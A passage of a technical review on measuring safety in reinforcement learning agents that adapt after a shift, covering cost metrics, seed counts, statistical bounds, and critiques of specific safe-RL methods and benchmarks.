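| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 667 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues attribute experience replay's low cost to slow learning. Its cost is less than a tenth of PPO's and lower than that of PPO-Lag, a method designed for safety, but its reward is only a quarter of PPO's. With the back leg missing, it had the lowest cost of all eight methods, at 25, and also the lowest reward, at 210, while the other seven had rewards of at least 1,089.

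The mug results are more extreme.

| Method | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 |

CPPO-PID has the lowest cost, but it almost never completes a task. It also has the best score for forgetting, because it learned almost nothing that it could later forget.

Failure doesn't always make an agent safer, though. A robot that can't run won't go too fast, but an arm that misses the button can still knock over the mug. On the button task alone, PPO succeeded every time and had the lowest average cost of any method, at 4,296, while PPO-Lag succeeded 28% of the time and had a cost of 121,709.

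The button task also shows that a short window can mislead. CPO's cost spiked both times the arm switched to the button, while Safe EWC's did not. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes, but they add that Safe EWC is probably prioritizing safety over performance, given its 14% success rate. Over the whole button task, however, Safe EWC's average cost was 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388, and its success rate was 39%, compared with 100% for CPO.

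### What one entry in the total covers

For each task, Coursey and colleagues calculate

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{costs}_i,$$

where N is the number of times the agent visits the task and "costs" is a list of costs during training. The paper doesn't specify whether an entry in that list covers a step, an episode or something longer. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, use the same formula and describe the entries as costs for each training step.

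The numbers are inconsistent with that description. In the 2025 paper, PPO with elastic weight consolidation finished with a reward of 4,690 on the intact runner. Over a 1,000-step episode, that reward requires an average speed of at least 4.69 metres per second. The limit is 3.2096, so most steps late in training must have had a cost of 1. But the total cost for each million-step visit is 25,044, which means only 2.5% of steps had a cost of 1.

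An entry is more likely to be the average episode cost in one round of training. The CPO program in the 2025 paper comes from SafePO, an open-source library. The example in SafePO's *Logger* adds up the cost of an episode, and the logger writes its figures once per round. SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization* lists a default of 20,000 steps per round, which would give 50 entries per visit. CPO's total of 832 on the intact runner would then be about 17 per episode, plausible for an agent with a budget of 25. The total of 25,044 would be about 500 unsafe steps per episode.

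If this is right, the rankings still hold as long as every method used rounds of the same length, but the totals are not counts of unsafe steps. With 20 episodes in a round, the runner's actual counts would be about 20 times higher.

### Comparing cost at the same reward

The simplest safeguard is to plot cost against reward, with one point per seed. Method D would then appear in the corner with no cost and no reward, so its low cost would not be mistaken for success. Plotting only the average across seeds can mislead. If the agents from three seeds run too fast and those from two stand still, the average suggests a fairly quick and fairly safe agent, although none of the five behaves that way. Even with one point per seed, the plot doesn't show when the cost occurred.

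A stricter approach is to compare cost only between methods with about the same reward. This is possible for four methods on the damaged four-legged robot.

| Method | Final reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,709 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 312 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 801 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 1,010 |

Safe EWC seems to get the same reward for less than half the cost, but the reward is measured over the last 20 episodes on each task, while the cost covers all of training. In the 2025 experiment with the same robot, Coursey and colleagues found that Safe EWC moved too slowly to have high costs for the first four to five million of eight million steps. CPO learned to run much sooner, so it spent more of its training near the speed limit. Slow learning probably explains some of Safe EWC's lower cost here too. Requiring the methods to match on average reward over the whole adaptation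 period, as well as on final reward, would catch this.

Two methods rarely happen to earn the same reward, so the evaluator can run each with several cost limits or penalty weights, plot cost against reward, and compare the curves at one reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit reduced reward much more than loosening it increased reward. Safe EWC needs a test like this on the mug tasks. Coursey and colleagues used a penalty weight of 5 throughout, so a step over the speed limit takes 5 off the reward, while a step with the mug lying flat takes off 450. The 14% success rate may reflect that weight more than the method itself. Comparing curves requires extra runs, and it can't include a method that never reaches the chosen reward.

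Another option is to count cost until the agent first reaches a target reward R*:

$$C_{\text{reach}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} C_k, \qquad \tau = \min\{k : G_k \ge R^*\},$$

where G_k is the return of episode k. This is one point on the curve of return against violations that Thomas and colleagues plot. Suppose A and C first reach the target in episode 4 and B in episode 5.

| Method | Target reached | Cost until then | Cost afterwards |
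|---|---|---|---|
| A | Episode 4 | 280 | 75 |
| B | Episode 5 | 140 | 140 |
| C | Episode 4 | 20 | 190 |
| D | Not in ten episodes | 0 so far | n/a |

C looks excellent only because its episode with a cost of 150 came one episode after it reached the target, so the last column is essential. An agent can also reach the target in one lucky episode, so it is better to require that its average reward over several episodes reach the target. The evaluator should fix the target in advance. A natural choice is the original policy's reward before the shift, or a stated fraction of it if the damage makes the full amount unattainable.

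The results must exclude D's zero from any average or ranking. They should mark it as "not reached" and give the number of seeds that failed in this way. They should also report the final reward, because a method that stops just short of the target gets the same label as one that never improves.

A third reason for low cost is that the safety constraint may be too easy to satisfy. On two tasks in CRAX, the benchmark suite from Tomilin and colleagues, even PPO, which ignores cost, ends within the budget, so staying within it there is no evidence that a safe learning method works. Including an agent that ignores cost is a simple way to find such tasks.

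### How much the seeds differ

Even a method that has learned its task may have a low cost by luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. For n seeds with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the method's true average is

$$\bar{C} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where t depends on the number of seeds. It is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for twenty. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average, provided the costs roughly follow a bell curve.

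Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly these intervals shrink by training eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With two seeds, the interval extended above and below the average by about 90% of its value. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, after which extra seeds helped much less. A 30% difference between two methods could therefore easily be chance with five seeds per method. Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

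Those percentages are for the finished policy, and they average reward and cost together. Much less is known about cost during learning. Tomilin and colleagues show that, with three seeds, the curves of different methods overlap for most of training, but they report violations during training as averages over ten seeds, without intervals.

Coursey and colleagues' results by task help fill the gap, because their totals cover training and they give a standard deviation over seeds. With five seeds, the formula above gives a median interval of roughly ±20% of the average for the four-legged robot, ±80% for the runner and ±140% for the mug tasks. The tasks differ from those in CRAX, so this isn't a direct comparison, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that five seeds are enough for adaptation cost just because they are enough for final scores.

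In the mug results, the standard deviation exceeds the average for six of the seven methods. Those standard deviations include differences between tasks as well as between seeds, so they would be large even if every seed gave the same result. But the standard deviation also exceeds the average within a single task for 12 of the 21 combinations of method and task. PPO's average cost on the faucet task is 289,831, with an interval from about −160,000 to 740,000. Cost can't be negative, so a normal distribution is a poor fit here. CPO's average is lower, at 106,108, but five seeds aren't enough to establish that CPO is safer than PPO on this task.

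The difference between CPO and Safe EWC on the same task is much clearer and is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval is about 58,000 to 155,000 for CPO and 11,000 to 22,000 for Safe EWC. But Safe EWC closed the faucet only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for CPO, so a statistical test can't replace checking whether the agent learned the task.

Experience replay's average cost on the intact runner is 1,871, with a standard deviation of 3,454 across five seeds. Because costs can't be negative, one seed must account for at least 85% of the combined cost. That seed's cost was about 8,000 or more, and the other four averaged 350 at most, which is lower than any other method's average. The high-cost seed may have been the only one that learned to run.

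The usual advice for outliers would make this worse by discarding the dangerous runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This is a sensible way to summarise reward, but it would hide high costs. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five seeds would cut experience replay's average cost from 1,871 to below 470. With so few seeds, reporting every seed's cost is better.

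Seeds can even differ in whether the robot moves at all. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot arms that learned from human examples. Four seeds of one policy succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of ten attempts, and they differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. In a study of cost, the seeds whose arm stayed still would have looked the safest.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

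The number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference Δ is approximately

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If σ is as large as the average cost, as in many of the mug results, detecting a method that halves the cost takes about 63 seeds per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives similar figures for small gains: 16 seeds for an improvement of five percentage points and 99 for two points. It stresses that σ has to come from independent runs. Fluctuations within one run, or between test questions, answer different questions.

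Pairing seeds can reduce the number needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends running every method on the same seeds and analysing the difference within each seed. After a shift, this means giving each method a copy of the same original policy and the same starting positions. Suppose one method's costs on three seeds are 100, 300 and 500, and another's are 80, 270 and 490. Each method's standard deviation is about 200, which hides the difference between the methods, but the paired differences are 20, 30 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10. Pairing helps only if seeds that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and this correlation may weaken as the two policies learn different things.

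### What zero violations can show

If an agent has no violations, the standard deviation is zero and the interval above has no width. That would imply certainty, which ten episodes cannot justify, so a different calculation is needed.

Suppose each of n independent episodes has probability p of going over budget. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would make the clean record very surprising:

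$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the violation rate could still be about 3% after 100 episodes without a violation, and it takes about 300 to lower that upper bound to 1%. For ten episodes, the approximation gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation in one episode out of four.

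The rule works well for a frozen policy, whose episodes are independent repetitions of the same behaviour, but not for the episodes of one adapting run. Each episode of an adapting run supplies the data for the next update, so early episodes can affect how safe later ones are. The chance of a violation also changes as the policy changes. It is often highest in the first episode after the shift, and each run has only one such episode.

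To see how much dependence matters, suppose one seed in five produces an agent that violates the budget in every episode, and the others never do. An evaluator runs five seeds for ten episodes each. The chance of seeing no violations is 33%, which is the chance that all five seeds produce agents that never violate the budget. If the 50 episodes were independent, it would be about 0.001%. When the evaluator sees no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, although the true rate is 20%.

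For a claim about the method, the evaluator should therefore count each seed once, according to whether it had any violation during the adaptation period. If five seeds all have no violations, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation in a new run is 45%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to learning success. If an agent fails to reach a goal on all 50 training seeds, its chance of reaching the goal on a new seed could still be up to 7.1%. The rule of three gives a slightly lower bound of 6% because it is one-sided, while the paper uses a two-sided interval. Showing with 95% confidence that a new adaptation run has less than a 5% chance of any violation takes 59 seeds without a violation.

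## Testing claims of safety at every step of adaptation

Some methods are claimed to keep the agent safe throughout adaptation, not just at the end. To test such a claim, an evaluator has to know what "safe" means. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit that permit very different behaviour: limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a high cost, and limits that apply at every time step.

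| Type of limit | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C_k] ≤ d | Any single episode can go over budget, by any amount |
| Probability | P(C_k > d) ≤ p | A share p of episodes can go over budget, by any amount |
| Every step | c_t ≤ τ for all t | No step over the limit |

According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limits on expected cost are popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so an algorithm can estimate both in the same way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates per-step limits with attempts to keep agents safe while they learn, for example in planetary exploration and healthcare.

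### What a guarantee in expectation permits

Suppose an agent has a cautious policy with an expected cost of 5 and a fast policy with an expected cost of 65. Before each episode, it picks the fast policy with probability 1/3 and sticks with its choice until the episode ends. The expected cost of this mixture is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 65 = 25,$$

so it meets a budget of 25 exactly. Yet one episode in three has an expected cost of 65, and the chance that ten episodes include at least one of these is 98%. The strong violation, which uses expected cost, is still zero.

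An expected cost limits how often very high costs can occur. If costs can't be negative, then by Markov's inequality the chance that an episode's cost is x or more is at most the expected cost divided by x. With an expected cost of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. Lowering that bound to 1% would require an expected cost of 1.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar conversion to limit the chance of any violation at all. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance, and suppose an episode visits T + 1 states. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), so an episode with N unsafe states costs N − δ in total. If the expected total is at most zero, then N averages at most δ, and at most a share δ of episodes can have a violation. (This is exact only without discounting.)

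The converse is false. An agent that spends ten steps in unsafe states in 1% of its episodes has an average N of 0.1, so it fails the test for δ = 0.05 even though 99% of its episodes have no violation.

### Updating a policy that is safe on every task

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu train the starting policy to maximise its reward after adapting, and they limit its expected cost on each task in the family.

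On a new task, a formula gives each updated policy directly. With a single cost constraint, it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(f(s,a) + \frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

where f(s,a) is the current policy's score for action a in state s. A(s,a) measures how much more reward the action leads to than the current policy earns on average, and A_c(s,a) is the equivalent for cost. The weight u is a Lagrange multiplier, and a larger η makes the change smaller. If the current policy is within budget and the step is small enough, the new policy is within budget too and earns at least as much reward. The same argument then applies to the next update, which is how the guarantee extends to the whole of adaptation.

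The theorem has a setting, ε, that trades safety against reward. It can take any value from 0 to

$$B = \frac{4\gamma\,\alpha A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R,$$

where γ is the discount factor, α is a constant, A_max is the largest value of A_c, and R depends on the distribution of tasks. The adapted policy's expected cost is at most d + B − ε. For reward, the theorem compares it with the best policy that keeps its cost to d − ε, and bounds how far it can fall short on average. With d = 25 and B = 10, the options look like this.

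| ε | Highest expected cost allowed | Budget of the policy used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 |

Strict safety requires ε = 10, but then the reward guarantee is relative to a policy with a budget of only 15. With ε = 0, the comparison is with the true optimum, but even the starting policy may be 10 over budget, so violations could begin in the first episode. The paper's title mentions both near-optimality and anytime safety, but the theorem does not guarantee both in full for any single value of ε.

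B may also be very large. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so B is below 25 only if αA_max R is below about 0.0006. If B is larger than the budget d and costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost of d − B or less, so the reward guarantee for the strict setting is empty.

A more serious problem for adaptation is that the formula requires the correct values of A and A_c for the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour note that the guarantee assumes the test task is known. After a shift, an agent must estimate these values from the few episodes it has run, and if it underestimates A_c, the update can take it over budget. Mestres et al. (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such errors in a different algorithm. They show that each update from a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least a chosen probability, if the agent runs enough episodes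 before the update.

For two of their simulated tasks, Xu and Zhu plot the maximum accumulated cost over all test tasks at each of about 15 adaptation steps, with the budget as a dashed line. This plot suits a claim of safety at every step because it would show a violation at step 3 even if step 15 were safe, and taking the maximum prevents a safe task from offsetting an unsafe one. They report strict compliance with the constraints.

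However, the maximum estimated cost over tasks can make a safe method look unsafe. Suppose 20 test tasks all have a true expected cost of 20, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 25.6 on average, which is over a budget of 25. Running more episodes per task reduces this problem.

### Mixing in a more rewarding policy

Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm uses mixtures like the one with costs of 5 and 65. In a simulator, it first collects a set of tasks that covers nearly all of the task distribution. It finds a near-optimal policy for each task in the set, as well as one policy that is safe on all of them. In the new environment, it then does the following:

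1. Choose the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward and give it a weight of zero, so that the agent runs only the safe policy.
2. Run episodes, and compare their average reward and cost with the predictions for the current mixture.
3. If the difference is too large to be due to chance and small training errors, discard the candidate and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, once there is enough data, increase the candidate's weight and go back to step 2.

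Because the agent picks one policy per episode, the mixture's expected cost is exactly the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. The algorithm can therefore calculate a weight that is safe even if the candidate is as bad as possible.

In the paper's notation, a policy is feasible if its constraint value is at least zero, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the value can't be lower than −10. Suppose the safe policy has a predicted value of 1. The algorithm relies on only half of this, to allow for errors in the estimate. Ignoring a small correction for training error, the first weight α has to satisfy

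$$0.5\,(1-\alpha) - 10\,\alpha \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \le \tfrac{1}{21}.$$

About one episode in 21 can therefore follow a policy that is maximally unsafe at every step, and the mixture is still feasible.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs in the new environment is feasible. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin on every task in the family, and that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour leave shifts in that distribution to future work, so the guarantee does not cover a fault that nobody simulated.

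The probability is at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution, although Ni and Kamgarpour's slides shorten this to 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01 and C = 100, the full expression gives a lower bound of 33%, not 99%. A smaller δ raises this bound but requires more training tasks.

The number of episodes is a bigger obstacle in practice. Under the published rule, the agent can't increase the candidate's weight until it has run at least 32 ln(4K/δ) episodes, where K is the total number of episodes, even with the largest possible safety margin. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is 288 episodes. An agent with only the 100 episodes that Josifovski and colleagues gave their robot arm would run the safe policy the whole time and never adapt.

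Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal and entering an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 10. The limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. The tasks differ in how often a random move replaces the one the agent chose. The best route is a shortcut between unsafe cells when moves are reliable, and a path around the edge of the grid when they aren't. The safe policy is the best policy for the task with the most frequent random moves.

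Ni and Kamgarpour compared their algorithm on ten test tasks with Xu and Zhu's method, DOPE+, and LB-SGD, which learns directly from experience without estimating the dynamics. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best baseline. The plotted constraint values are averages over ten runs, each on a different task, so safe tasks could offset an unsafe one, which could not happen with Xu and Zhu's maximum.

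A limit of 1.5 allows frequent violations, even though each unsafe cell has a cost of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering an unsafe cell at step 5 adds 5.9 to the discounted cost. A policy that did this in one episode out of four would have an expected cost of 1.48 and be feasible. Entering an unsafe cell at step 19 adds only 1.35, so a feasible policy could do that in every episode.

In their lay summary, Ni and Kamgarpour describe the challenge as adapting quickly while ensuring that "safety is never violated during learning". The phrase is accurate if safety means expected cost, but most readers would take it to mean that the robot never hits anything.

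To test the actual claim, the evaluator should log which of the two policies the agent picked in each episode. In a simulator, they can run the safe policy and the candidate separately, then calculate the expected cost for every weight the algorithm used. This takes far fewer episodes than testing each mixture. If the two policies always cost 5 and 65, a single run of each would be enough, but estimating the mixture's average cost to within 1 would take about 3,100 episodes.

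### Predicting whether a violation will ever happen

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, criticise limits on expected cost because they allow an agent to be unsafe in particular states. Their method estimates the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state:

$$Q_h(s,u) = P(\tau = \infty) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} g(s_t)\right],$$

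where u is the next action, τ is the time of the first violation, and g is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. A single unsafe step makes the whole product zero, so safe steps can't offset it.

Here, s includes the agent's physical state and its belief about the task, which is a probability for each possible task given what the agent has observed so far. The belief matters because a speed that is safe on a dry road may not be safe if the road could be icy.

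The estimate still averages over the possible tasks, though. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the road is dry rather than icy, and an action is always safe on a dry road but certain to cause a crash on ice. The action's value is 0.95, so it would pass a threshold of 0.95 even if the road were icy.

The infinite product is hard to learn, so Li and colleagues use a version in which the episode may end after any step, with probability 1 − γ_h. This version approaches the original as γ_h approaches 1, but at smaller values it can overestimate the chance of staying safe through a long episode. If every step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation and γ_h = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.91, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is only 37%.

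In the practical algorithm, neural networks estimate the belief and the safety value. If the value of a proposed action is too low, a separate policy trained only for safety chooses the action instead. All network weights stay fixed in the new environment, and the agent adapts by updating its belief. The theorems concern the exact values and don't bound the networks' errors, so the agent that actually runs has no proven level of safety, only experimental evidence.

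Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. In one benchmark, the robot has to run forwards or backwards as fast as it can without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so safety and reward conflict in about half the tasks. The two baselines were PEARL, which infers the task from recent experience and does not account for cost, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a limit on expected cost.

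PEARL had high returns and severe violations. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations but didn't get close to zero. The new method had almost none in either benchmark, with competitive returns. These are averages over three seeds. Li and colleagues left out the methods of Xu and Zhu, Khattar and colleagues, and Cho and Sun because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from them with the same amount of interaction, so the experiment doesn't show how the new method compares with others designed for safe adaptation.

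These benchmarks are also a weak test of the paper's main idea. The tasks within each benchmark differ only in their rewards and share a speed limit. Whether an action will lead to speeding therefore doesn't depend on the task, so the agent doesn't need a belief about the task to stay safe. A better test would vary the friction or the speed limit between tasks, so that a wrong belief could cause a violation.

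The reported metric is the number of unsafe steps per episode, plotted against training progress. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure the probability that the method estimates. An average of one unsafe step per episode could mean that every episode has one, or that one episode in a hundred has 100 and the other 99 have none.

The time of the first violation distinguishes the two. For each run, the evaluator records the number of steps from the shift to the first unsafe step, or notes that there wasn't one. They can then plot the share of runs still free of violations after each step. The step count should continue across episodes, since otherwise an agent that learned only by having a violation in its first episode would look safe in all the others.

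Testers can also check the predictions themselves. Among actions with a predicted value of about 0.95, about 95% should lead to no violation. The learned value applies when the agent follows the safety policy after the action and the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ_h, so test runs have to meet the same conditions for a fair comparison.

### A bound on the long-run cost rate

The adaptive shield from Kwon and colleagues has a guarantee of a different kind. Their theorem bounds the average cost per step over an infinitely long run:

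$$\lim_{H\to\infty}\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

With probability at most δ, the shield's prediction error is larger than its safety margin, and the proof then uses the worst possible cost of 1. Otherwise, the agent incurs a cost only if the shield finds no safe action, and ε̄ accounts for such steps.

Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%. If the shield always has a safe action available, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. If it runs out of safe actions 5% of the time (ε̄ = 5%), the bound allows 69. The theorem guarantees only that ε̄ is between 0 and 1, and at ε̄ = 1 the bound is 1, which any agent satisfies. The bound is therefore informative only once someone has measured ε̄.

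*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that being safe on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for a whole run to be safe. If 2% of steps are unsafe, they could all fall in one episode out of fifty. If unsafe steps occurred independently, practically every 1,000-step episode would have at least one.

The infinite horizon is the main weakness for adaptation. An agent could violate safety at each of its first 100,000 steps without changing the limit. The proof also assumes that the error margin is correct 98% of the time. The shield uses conformal prediction to set this margin from recent prediction errors. Just after a shift, most of those errors still come from the old dynamics, so the margin is likely to be too small when accuracy matters most. The shield adjusts the margin as new errors come in, but the theorem doesn't give a rate for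 this adjustment.

The experiments, however, are closer to a real shift than those for the other three methods. Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with their safety-focused training objective, consistently balanced return and cost rate well. Six baselines did worse overall, even though they received the true values of the hidden parameters. The results average 100 test episodes for each of three trained policies, so they don't show whether violations occurred mostly at the start of an episode, before the shield had learned the new dynamics.

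Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people rely on the guarantee when its assumptions don't hold. They recommend reporting failures and how often the shield is triggered, which was between 7% and 29% of the time in their tests. An evaluator should also report the two quantities in the bound, which are the share of steps on which the shield found no safe action and the share on which the prediction error exceeded the margin, both measured over short windows after the shift.

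### Matching the measurement to the claim

The right test depends on what a method claims. A single episode with a cost as high as 65 doesn't disprove a claim about expected cost, and a good average can't confirm a claim about every state. The table gives a suitable test for each method.

| Method | What the authors claim | What they report | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhu | Expected cost within budget after every update, if the task is known | Maximum cost over test tasks at each step | Repeated rollouts of every intermediate policy on each task |
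| Ni and Kamgarpour | Expected cost of every policy within the limit, with high probability | Constraint value, averaged over ten tasks | Repeated rollouts of the safe policy and each candidate |
| Li and colleagues | Near-zero violations in experiments, using a learned probability of never being unsafe | Unsafe steps per episode | Time of first violation |
| Kwon and colleagues, shield | Bounded average cost rate in the long run | Cost rate over 100 test episodes | Cost rate over long runs, with prediction failures and steps without a safe action |

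For the two claims about expected cost, the evaluator should also report the distribution of episode costs and the cost of the worst episode. The distribution can't refute either claim, but it shows how costs vary between episodes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the mixture example, a histogram would have one peak near 5 and another near 65, with few or no episodes near the average of 25.

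Repeated rollouts also create a multiple-testing problem. Suppose an evaluator checks 15 intermediate policies, each exactly at the budget, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Dividing the 5% by the number of policies keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but each check then needs more episodes to detect a real violation.

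## Ranking adaptive methods and choosing which metric should decide

The developers of methods A, B and C could each truthfully claim that their method is the safest. The table lists the results from the ten-episode example, with a budget of 25.

| Metric | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 10 | 28 | 20 | A, C, B |
| First of five safe episodes in a row | 5 | none | 6 | A, C, B |
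| Total adaptation cost | 355 | 280 | 210 | C, B, A |
| Signed violation | 105 | 30 | −40 | C, B, A |
| Share of episodes over budget | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | C, A, B |
| Total excess cost | 180 | 30 | 125 | B, C, A |
| Mean of the worst two episodes | 100 | 28 | 85 | B, C, A |
| Worst-episode cost | 120 | 28 | 150 | B, A, C |

Five of the six possible rankings of the three methods appear in the last column. The costs were invented to make the metrics disagree, so the example shows only that the choice of metric can change the ranking.

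Metrics in actual use sometimes produce the same ranking. *SafeManip* ranks robot policies by how often they violate a safety property and by the number of violations per opportunity to commit one. The two rankings are identical on both of its benchmarks.

An agent's failure to learn can also look like a disagreement between metrics. In the results of Ray and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian ended training with less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian (1.8% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 2.6%), but its cost rate over all of training was higher (26.5%, compared with 24.5%). Nearly all of the difference in cost rate comes from the four-legged robot, on which PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward. PPO-Lagrangian did better than TRPO-Lagrangian on both measures on the wheeled car, and worse on both on the simplest robot.

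### Fast learning and training violations in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared plain PPO with seven cost-aware methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method wins a task at a given level if it has the highest final reward among the methods with a final cost below 25. P3O, which strengthens its penalty for as long as the policy is over budget, has the most wins, with 8 out of 24. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, is second with 6.

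For four of the methods, they also measured what happened during training at the easiest level, Level 1. Reward efficiency is the average reward over training, divided by the best final reward that any method other than plain PPO reached on that task:

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{1}{R^{\star}\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} R(t)\,dt,$$

where R(t) is the episode return after t steps, R* is that best final reward, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A method whose reward rises in a straight line from zero to R* scores 0.5. PPO-PID in the table is the same type of method as CPPO-PID.

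| Method | Wins, all levels | Wins, Level 1 | Level 1 tasks within budget at the end | Mean reward efficiency, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.59 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 1 | 6 of 8 | below 0.59 |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.51 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0.48 |

P3O also had the highest cumulative violation (CumViol, the average excess as a fraction of the budget) on every Level 1 task except Point Circle, where a robot must circle a point without leaving the arena. But Tomilin and colleagues also report that no method went over budget on two of the other tasks. All four methods must tie at zero on those two, so P3O can be strictly the worst on at most five tasks.

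The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Over budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes, but less than PPO-Lag |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods end within budget, but three of them exceeded it during training, which the final costs don't show. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps of training contain at least 250,000 episodes. P3O exceeded the budget by an average of more than 25 per episode, so its total excess cost is more than 6 million. FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout, but it barely learned to run.

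The Level 1 results support the conclusion that P3O learns fastest on average and violates the budget most while doing so. They don't establish that the best method by final performance is also the most dangerous during learning, because the eight wins span three levels, while the violation data cover only Level 1, the easiest. On that level alone, P3O and PPO-Lag tie with two wins each.

Wins are also a crude measure. One of P3O's eight wins is for the hardest version of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. P3O's reward was 0.1, compared with 0.0 for the other methods within budget and 15.6 for plain PPO. On the Level 1 version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward, at 37.2, but its final cost of 25.1 was over budget, so PPO-Lag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

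PPO-Lag and PPO-PID better illustrate what training violations can add to a comparison. PPO-Lag's two Level 1 wins are on Point Goal and Humanoid Velocity, where it beat PPO-PID by about 1% each time. That is less than the uncertainty of about 5% that Tomilin and colleagues report even for their easiest tasks with ten seeds. During training, PPO-PID violated the budget less than PPO-Lag on every task where either violated it. When final results are this close, the violations are a good reason to choose PPO-PID for Humanoid Velocity.

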